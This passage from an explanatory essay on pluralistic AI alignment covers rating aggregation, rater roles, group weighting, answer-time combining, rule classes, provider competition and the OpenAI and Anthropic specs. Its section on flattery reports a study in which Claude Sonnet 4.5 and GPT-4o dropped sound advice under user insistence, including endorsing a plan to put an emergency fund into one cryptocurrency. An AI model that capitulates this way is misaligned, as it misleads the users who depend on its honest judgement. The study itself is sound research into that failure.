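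The 53% and 22% are ratios between two reductions, while the group differences are points on the scoring scale. The reduction was 8.4 points smaller with majority voting and 4.4 points smaller with the two-point scale. The choice of scale therefore mattered about as much as the choice between women's and men's ratings (3.4 points), although 22% looks much larger. Emotional awareness is harder to compare with either, because GPT-4o-mini scored it only as present or absent.

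Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the result for averaging suggests a narrower explanation. Averaging leaves one rating per response, as majority voting does, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. Unlike majority voting, it reflects how strongly people agree or disagree. If three people answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", their average is close to neutral, but no answer has a majority. The researchers broke such ties at random, according to the extended version of the paper (2025). With about three raters and five possible answers, ties were probably common, which may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rating at random.

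Two of the other comparisons are also less clear than they look. Keeping only unanimous ratings left the models with fewer examples, so the small dataset may explain the poor result. The researchers created the shorter scales by merging five-point ratings, and they dropped the neutral ones from the two-point version. This shows what is lost by discarding detail, but people might have answered a real yes-or-no question differently.

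A bigger problem is that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. In a check on 50 responses, its scores agreed with two human experts' 85% of the time. But it applied one standard to every model, even though the raters disagreed about toxicity. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women, so a model trained on men's ratings could have written what those men found acceptable and still scored worse. The experiment is good evidence that these choices change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about which option best serves a divided population.

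### Choices the experiment left fixed

The study also depended on value choices that the researchers did not vary. To get a range of responses, they told a language model to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, with a focus on equality, or with no special instruction. Raters could therefore judge answers written from a Republican voter's perspective but not from a Democratic voter's.

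The make-up of the sample also affects how much weight each group's preferences get. 587 participants described themselves as liberal or rather liberal, and 208 as conservative or rather conservative. If a developer keeps every rating, liberals have nearly three times as much influence as conservatives. The researchers acknowledge that conservatives were underrepresented. They also excluded about a quarter of their recruits for failing quality checks. One check flagged people who gave the same rating on all five qualities, which usually indicates carelessness but could occasionally be sincere.

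Converting ratings into rewards involves another choice. For a comparison between DPO and GRPO, "strongly disagree" that a response is toxic earned a reward of 1.0, "disagree" 0.8, "neutral" 0.5, "agree" 0.2 and "strongly agree" 0. These uneven steps favour a response that satisfies two people mildly over one that satisfies only one of them strongly. If both people disagree that response A is toxic, its average reward is 0.8. If one strongly disagrees that response B is toxic and the other is neutral, its average is 0.75. With even steps, the two responses would tie. A reader could discover this effect only by working through a formula in the paper's supplement.

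To train models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, the researchers put the comparisons for both qualities into one dataset. DPO on this dataset lowered toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when it trained on toxicity alone. It raised emotional awareness by 0.084, almost the same as when it trained on that quality alone. The number of comparisons for each quality therefore helped set the trade-off between them, without anyone stating how much each should count.

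### What the raters are for

Whether majority voting is a mistake depends on what the raters are supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgement by applying the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to assess. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, so that their decision counts because they are a representative group, whether or not it matches an independent standard.

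Suppose five people rate the offensiveness of a joke from 1 to 5 and give it 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, for an average of 2.6. If all five are trying to apply one company policy and sometimes get it wrong, averaging is a sensible way to reduce the error. The designers can also overrule the result, because the policy is theirs.

If the ratings are evidence about harm, the same average may be wrong, because the two people who answered 5 may belong to the group the joke targets and know more about its effects. Averaging would then weaken the best evidence available. If the ratings are evidence about community opinion, the average of 2.6 matches nobody's view, and the result to report is that 60% find the joke harmless and 40% find it very offensive.

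If the five people hold authority, the average is one possible compromise and must be defended as fair. Majority voting would instead give a rating of 1. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule even when they lose, especially if they might win on other issues. This defence offers little to a group that loses every time. He also doubts that raters recruited in the usual way have any authority, since that would require a random or representative sample and a company willing to be bound by the raters' decisions.

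Majority voting is easier to defend for factual questions, such as whether a drug dose is correct. If 11 people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. The same code could count their votes and the votes on the joke.

A similar confusion can affect the choice of raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods for choosing which annotators to ask, so as to learn the most about the reward on a limited budget. A common version gives each annotator a "rationality" parameter, which is higher the more reliably they pick the response with the higher reward. This makes sense when some people know more than others. But if the method assumes one shared reward, it can't easily distinguish a person with different values from a careless one. An annotator who agrees with the shared reward on only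 half the comparisons looks as if they were choosing at random, so the method is unlikely to ask them again. If the raters are supposed to represent a population, this in effect excludes people for disagreeing.

Coyne warns that companies may describe their raters as having one role while using them in another. This can lead to what he calls "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents the model's behaviour as the judgement of experts or the public, although it selected the raters for agreeing with its own staff. The company then seems less responsible for harmful outputs than it is. The risk exists at every placement, since a company could also choose a set of communities and then say that those communities decided. Technical reports often omit some or all of the reasons for such choices, which makes the raters' role hard for outsiders to check.

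His remedy is to separate the qualities that raters judge and give each its own pipeline, with a suitable role for the raters. He accepts that someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict.

### Drawing and counting the groups

Developers who combine preferences in the training objective have to write down the welfare rule. To optimize for the worst-off group, for example, they have to program a minimum over groups. The group boundaries are harder to see. In MaxMin-RLHF, developers set the number of groups, and the algorithm assigns people to them.

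According to Wu and Bodhwani, dividing people into smaller groups reveals more disagreement but leaves fewer people for estimating each group's preferences. Ali and colleagues' sample included 138 Black participants and 208 who leaned conservative. If the two traits were independent, about 26 people would have both. With five responses each, they would supply around 130 toxicity ratings, which is very few for fitting a separate reward. A developer may reasonably decide against giving such a small group its own reward, even though a worst-off rule then can't protect it.

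Overall results can hide the effects of these boundaries. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still matches the overall 50%, so an outsider who has only that figure would see no error.

How developers count groups also matters. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting a perspective in two can increase its influence under equal weights. In Modular Pluralism, each political leaning has one news model and one social media model, giving it a third of the total weight. If a developer replaced the right-leaning news model with two, one for business news and one for religious news, the right would have three of seven models and 43% of the weight, even if nobody's views had changed. The left and the centre would each fall to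 29%.

Weights based on population shares avoid this if the two new models divide the old one's share. Exact copies also don't affect a worst-off rule, because counting a group twice doesn't change which group does worst. But splitting a group into parts with different preferences can change the rule's result, since one part may be worse off than the whole group was.

Leaving a group out is harder to correct. In a mixture of models, an answer's probability can't exceed the highest probability that any single model gives it. Suppose an omitted community would choose an answer 60% of the time and none of the existing models gives it more than 5%. The mixture will give that answer at most 5% of the time, however the developer sets the weights. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that weighting can't recover a missing community or perspective. The same limit applies to a pooled reward or a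 training objective, because developers can't weight ratings that nobody collected. Once somebody notices the gap, it is easier to fill with separate models.

### How transparent combining at answer time is

Combining preferences at answer time seems the most transparent placement, because the weights are a short list of numbers and the prompt is in plain English. The developer can also show users each community's comment beside the final answer, a readable record that a single trained policy doesn't provide. Wu and Bodhwani agree that separate components make a system easier to inspect, but note that this moves the problem of coverage to the earlier choice of components.

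*Modular Pluralism* uses its visible weights only when it has to match a population's answers. For an Overton answer, the larger model receives all the comments with the instruction "Please comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages." This instruction doesn't specify how much space each community gets or whether every comment has to appear. Feng and colleagues had to measure the larger model's behaviour to learn that only about half of the comments reached the answer.

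Language models don't seem to represent all views equally when they summarise public consultations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) evaluated 18 models as summarisers. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were worse at representing people who said yes than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

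The researchers also used software to flag opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they compared randomly chosen opinions with the rest, in the same proportions, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority group doesn't explain the result. The opinions people considered unusual and those the software flagged overlapped by less than 10%, so a summariser adjusted to protect one set might do little for the other.

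The gaps are small, and a trained model measured them. Its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, though the general-purpose models tested did worse. Summarising 1,000 opinions is also a different task from summarising six comments. Even so, an outsider with the complete prompt and all the opinions would not have found this pattern without a similar test.

The choice of components can be as hard to see as the combiner. *Modular Pluralism* relies mainly on existing collections of political text, so its first communities reflect what other researchers had already gathered. Its ethics statement warns that a poorly designed set of communities could reinforce stereotypes. Zhong and colleagues leave the choice to DeepSeek-R1, the language model that invents EthosAgents' characters. Users could read the list of characters, but it changes with each situation, and no person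 decided which views to include. Population weights also make little sense here, because the characters are invented and have no census figures.

Answer-time combining does best on the third test because a developer can change the weights or the prompt without retraining. But changes this easy can also go unnoticed. A company could change the weights after publishing a list of them, and the list would no longer describe the system. Outsiders would need a dated record of every change. If the company publishes none of this, the weights and prompt are as hidden from users as a private reward model.

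### The same scrutiny for explicit pooling

A developer who fits a reward model for each person and combines the rewards by a formula can publish the formula, its settings and a description of the people involved. This does better on the first test than a summariser, which follows no stated rule for weighing one comment against another. If the developer keeps the personal reward models, an auditor can also use each one to score any answer the system gives. Interconnects argues that reward models are a neglected tool for making alignment transparent and auditing it. Explicit pooling does worse on the third test, because changing the formula generally means training the policy again.

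A published formula also leaves open what the ratings mean. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies the freedom annotators have in deciding which response is better. It examines two public datasets of human judgements about safety, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, neither of which comes with a complete list of the principles behind it. The researchers therefore took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI and had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair better followed each principle.

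In 15% to 20% of pairs, the principles conflicted, so choosing a response meant putting one principle above another. The datasets record which response the annotators chose but not why. In other pairs, at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it. Annotators still picked the other response in 28.9% of these cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. The annotators weren't instructed to follow the 21 principles, GPT-4o may have misread some of the pairs, and annotators may have had good reasons that the list leaves out.

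Their method can recover some of the hidden priorities afterwards. For each pair of principles, they count how often annotators side with each one when the two conflict. They fit a weight to each principle so that the difference between two weights predicts which principle annotators will favor, much as the Bradley–Terry model predicts choices between responses. A developer using explicit pooling could do this for each group of raters and publish the weights next to the formula. Readers would then know, for example, whether one group usually puts privacy above helpfulness.

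Knowing the reward still may not reveal the finished model's priorities. On HH-RLHF, the reward models Buyl and colleagues tested went against the agreed principles 21% to 23% of the time, fairly close to the human annotators. The researchers then used reward models trained on human judgements to train two language models, and asked each which response in a pair was better. Training barely moved either model towards the annotators' priorities. Llama-3 8B went against the agreed principles 66% of the time before training and 67% afterwards, while Mistral-7B went from 8% to 9%.

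These figures come from asking the models to judge other responses, and a model's own answers might have changed more. But an auditor who had only the reward models would have expected both language models to have similar priorities, although one went against the principles more than seven times as often as the other. So besides publishing the pooled reward, the developer has to test the policy's answers and report how well they suit each group whose preferences went into the reward.

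## Which decisions need one common answer, and designs that mix placements

Some disagreements between users never have to be settled. If one person wants two-line answers and another wants two pages, an assistant can give each what they asked for. It can also explain assisted dying from a Catholic outlook to one user and a utilitarian outlook to another. These decisions are private because they affect only the user, while shared decisions also affect other people.

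Personal models make aggregation unnecessary for private decisions. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer short answers. A single policy that always answers briefly disappoints the other 30. If each user has their own setting, nobody has to weigh the preferences of the 70 against those of the 30.

When a group has to make one decision, giving each member a personal model only postpones combining their preferences. If someone posts another member's home address on a forum, and 60 of 100 members' models favour leaving the post up, the forum still needs a rule for turning 100 verdicts into one, even if every model is perfectly accurate. Personal filters wouldn't protect the member whose address was posted, because the danger comes from members who still see the post. A hospital with one kidney and two matching patients has the same problem, since each patient's model may favour giving the kidney to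 that patient.

Requests for dangerous help need one common answer because the help can harm other people, even though only one person asks and reads the answer. If a personal model handles the request, only the asker's preferences count. If even one personal model in a million helps its owner make a pathogen, everyone else is at risk.

A system can also leave some shared decisions to people. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes this for content moderation. The system sends high-risk or legally sensitive cases to a person, even if the automated judgements agree. It decides other cases itself when the judgements agree on both the decision and the reasons, and may do so despite disagreement if the risk is low and human review is expensive.

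Small groups also make shared decisions. Suppose three friends rate one restaurant 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 6. Adding the ratings favours the first restaurant, while protecting the least satisfied friend favours the second. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tests whether a language model faced with such a decision picks an option or first asks how to combine the preferences. When the prompt specified whether the user kept or delegated that choice, either almost all responses committed to an option or almost none did. Without such an instruction, a model that names a restaurant may have chosen the rule for the group.

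### Sorting rules before combining preferences

*Position: Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning* (2026) argues that developers should sort behavioural rules into three classes before they combine anyone's preferences:

- Class I contains public prohibitions, which are suitable for aggregation. A ban on bomb-making help would plausibly belong here.
- Class II covers matters of reasonable disagreement, such as whether an assistant may swear. These get defaults that users can change.
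- Class III protects rights or vulnerable users, for instance by keeping medical records confidential. These rules become constraints, with a way to appeal.

The paper bases its case on three impossibility theorems. Besides Arrow's, it cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to any voting rule that always picks a single winner and allows at least three options to win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. The third theorem, by the economist Amartya Sen, is the most relevant to private decisions.

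Sen's problem can arise when an assistant chooses who hears a crude joke. Ann dislikes crude jokes and Ben likes them. The assistant can tell one to Ann, to Ben or to nobody. Ann would most like nobody to hear it, but would rather hear it herself than have Ben enjoy it. Ben would most like Ann to hear it, then himself, then nobody. If each person controls what they hear, telling Ben beats telling nobody, and telling nobody beats telling Ann. But they both prefer telling Ann to telling Ben, so the three options form a cycle. No rule can respect both each person's control over their own conversations and the preference they share.

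Sorting breaks the cycle by treating Ben's conversations as private, which means ignoring Ann's preference about them. Few people would object to this for jokes, but many would if the assistant mocked a prophet in somebody else's conversation, and they might deny that this is a private matter.

The sorting is therefore a shared decision that somebody has to make. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that designers state who has the authority to decide whether a rule is open to aggregation, configurable or non-negotiable. It also provides a six-step procedure and a disclosure checklist. Disclosure would help outsiders object, but it wouldn't give a company the right to decide. The same theorems could apply to a public vote on the classes, because majorities can cycle over three classes just as they can over three responses.

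The theorems also don't prove that developers must sort first. Maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's impossibility result, and his theorem doesn't cover rules that use the strength of people's preferences. The better argument for sorting is that a majority shouldn't be able to vote away someone's rights, however well the voting rule works.

### Fixed constraints and adjustable trade-offs

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proposes that training should produce reusable representations of objectives and safety limits. The limits would stay fixed, while users or developers would adjust the trade-offs between objectives when the model answers. The paper describes retraining a large model for every set of preferences as infeasible. Even five objectives, with weights in steps of 10% that add up to 100%, allow 1,001 possible settings.

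A constraint can exclude an option however well it scores on everything else, which a weight can't do. Suppose an investment's score is its percentage return minus its percentage risk. An option with a 60% return and a 45% risk scores 15, and one with a 40% return and a 30% risk scores 10. Doubling the weight on risk reverses the order, but the riskier option wins again if its return rises to 80%. A rule against any risk above 40% excludes that option whatever its return.

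*GUIDE* (2026), a design for helping one user make decisions, uses hard rules to disqualify options, and soft rules and numerical weights to influence the choice among the rest. It stores rules learned from survey data separately from rules the user has stated, so the system can distinguish what similar people want from what this person asked for.

In *GUIDE*, the user can state a limit. For a shared model, somebody else has to decide which limits are fixed, and this is the most serious objection to the proposal. For example, honesty could be a fixed constraint or an objective to trade off against kindness. Even constraints that people agree on involve trade-offs. Nearly every chemistry answer has some tiny chance of helping an attacker, so a rule that allowed no risk would block almost all of them. The developer has to choose an acceptable level of risk, and users can't adjust it afterwards.

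The limits also have to hold at every setting of the weights, so safety tests on the separate components aren't enough.

### When providers compete for users

Both proposals assume a developer who wants to serve people with different values. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead studies providers with aims of their own. In its model, each provider commits to a policy for how it will converse. Every user then chooses the provider that serves them best, talks to it and acts. Providers can use a different policy for each user in the personalised version, but must use the same one for everyone in the anonymous version, as with a model that anyone can download.

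The main condition is called Weak Market Alignment. Each provider's utility must be a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action. For every user i, it must also be possible to write

user i's utility = w₁ · F₁ᵢ + w₂ · F₂ᵢ + … + constant,

where Fⱼᵢ is provider j's benefit from user i's action and no weight w is negative. No single provider has to share the user's aims, as long as the providers' biases cancel out.

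Suppose a doctor is choosing between two drugs, and each drug's manufacturer offers an AI assistant. The doctor gets a utility of 1 for prescribing the right drug. Each manufacturer also gets 1 if the doctor prescribes the right drug, plus 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes its own. The manufacturers' average utility is the doctor's utility plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the condition holds.

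Collina and colleagues prove that, in every Nash equilibrium of the personalised version, each user does at least as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information these providers share. If the doctor were doing worse, either manufacturer could attract the doctor by offering that ideal assistant. In equilibrium, neither manufacturer would gain from this. The doctor's utility is the average of the manufacturers' benefits minus a constant, so the doctor wouldn't gain either, which contradicts the assumption that the doctor was doing worse.

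The guarantee weakens when the biases cancel only approximately. If the doctor can also prescribe a generic drug that neither manufacturer sells, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.1. If the manufacturers care only about sales, the guarantee gives no useful protection, because no mix of their benefits depends on which drug is right.

Anonymous models can serve every user badly even when the condition holds exactly. In an example adapted from the proof, two users try to guess a number from 1 to 100 that both providers know. A correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess 0, and not guessing 0.02. The first provider wants the first user to guess correctly, but cares twice as much that the second user doesn't guess. The second provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. With personalised models, each provider can tell the number only to the user it wants to guess correctly. With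 anonymous models, telling one user means telling both, so a provider that reveals the number loses more than it gains. Both providers revealing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, and in it each user gets 0.02 instead of 1.

The guarantee holds for anonymous models under a stronger condition, which requires that each provider's utility be a non-negative weighted sum of the users' own utilities and that providers be able to reveal everything they know. But one new user can break this guarantee. In another example, a provider tells its only user everything. When a second user arrives whom the provider wants to keep uninformed, it stays silent, and the first user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee when someone new joins, although the new user may not get one.

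Collina and colleagues checked the conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The weaker condition held approximately, and the fit improved as they added models, though some groups remained harder to serve. Errors for the stronger condition were about 40% larger. The models weren't competing for the groups, so the results support the assumptions about preferences but don't show whether competing providers would behave as predicted.

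The theory also assumes that users can tell which provider serves them best, which is difficult for someone seeking medical advice. More importantly, it assumes that each user's utility depends only on that user's own action, so the guarantee covers only private decisions. If a user is planning an attack, a provider that serves them well makes other people worse off.

### When adapting becomes flattery

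Users may choose the assistant that agrees with them over the one that helps them most. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a model can look pluralistic across a population while flattering each person in it. If 60% of users support a policy and 40% oppose it, a model that repeats each user's view back to them will match that split exactly, but no user will hear the other side.

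They wrote 198 two-turn conversations on subjects such as health, finance and personal relationships. In each, a user makes a debatable claim, then insists on it without giving new evidence. In one example, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The assistant warns against the plan, then endorses it when the user says to stop being so cautious.

Three outside annotators coded the answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of conversations. The annotators judged 18.4% of its revisions to be based on reasons and 49.1% to be capitulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user's view 81.4% of the time, and 62.3% of its revisions were judged to be capitulation. Both models kept their positions more often on factual questions than on interpersonal and professional ones.

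Some of this movement may have been justified, because the user's original claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations. The annotators also had to code ambiguous revisions as capitulation, which raises the capitulation figure, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. They acknowledge that whether a revision counts as "principled" depends on whose standards the annotators apply.

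The study shows that two older models often gave in to insistence. Neither was personalised, so the study doesn't show that a personal model would be worse, and newer models may behave differently. But the concern applies to personal reward models, which learn from one person's approval. If that person tends to approve of agreement, training will reward it. Personalising tone while keeping one standard of factual accuracy for everyone would limit the damage, but it doesn't cover questions of value, where the tested models gave in most.

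### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's rules rank above developers' instructions, which rank above users' instructions. A hard rule takes priority over a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be made fun of overrides a default against abuse.

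OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most rules remain adjustable defaults, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

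Under the update, users can also ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't flatter them by adopting one merely because they would probably like to hear it. Preferences inferred from memory must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls itself the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and says that its content directly shapes the model's behaviour. It contains a few hard constraints and leaves much of the rest to Claude's judgement. A separate usage policy governs what customers may do. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combines rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites in one section and adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously.

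| Layer | Who decided | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hard rules | OpenAI | Before training, as a written text |
| OpenAI's defaults on truthfulness and objectivity | OpenAI, unless a developer or user explicitly asks for something else | Before training, with changes at answer time |
| OpenAI's defaults on tone and style | OpenAI at first, then the developer or user | Mostly at answer time |
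| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic, with outside contributors | Before training, as a written text |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Anthropic | Outside the model, as rules for customers |

Both companies therefore mix placements. Each serves everyone with one model, sets the shared rules in its own text, and lets individual preferences enter through instructions and context. Neither arrangement resembles a vote among community models. When a developer and a user disagree, OpenAI's rule gives the developer strict priority. OpenAI's March post leaves out the details of training, so we can't tell from it whether the training objective keeps any group's preferences separate.

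The companies also choose which decisions are shared and which are left to users. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version after considering public feedback. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the October update moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. He regrets the change, though he cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. Side effects often fall on other people, so there is a good case for treating this as a shared decision.

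Anthropic says that many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models, contributed to Claude's constitution. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* credits the document with disclosing even awkward priorities, such as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators. Readers can object to that priority because it is public, but Anthropic still decides whether to change it.

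### Running costs and ease of revision

A single trained policy takes the least computation to run. *Modular Pluralism* uses six community models, each with seven billion parameters, to write comments for a larger model. If the larger model has 13 billion parameters and every text is the same length, generating the comments and the answer takes about four times the computation of generating the answer alone. The larger model also has to read the comments, and it runs six times for a distributional answer.

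Other ways of combining preferences at answer time take different amounts of compute. Multiplying the policies of ten people means running ten models for every token. Freedman's jury generates ten candidate answers, but adding jurors takes little extra compute because they share reward components. Storing a person's preferences in the prompt needs only one model, but it has to process a longer prompt each time.

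Separate models are quicker to revise, since a developer can change a weight in seconds. Revising a trained policy takes longer, even if its training target is a text that anyone can edit. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and it admits that training can lag behind the text or teach something inconsistent with it.

Whether retraining or combining separate models is cheaper depends on how many answers the system gives between revisions. Suppose retraining costs $1 million and combining models adds a tenth of a cent to each answer. The extra running cost reaches $1 million after a billion answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a day gets there in ten days, so retraining is cheaper unless it revises its rule more often than that. A community service that gives 10,000 answers a day would take more than 270 years, so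 combining models is cheaper for any realistic revision schedule.
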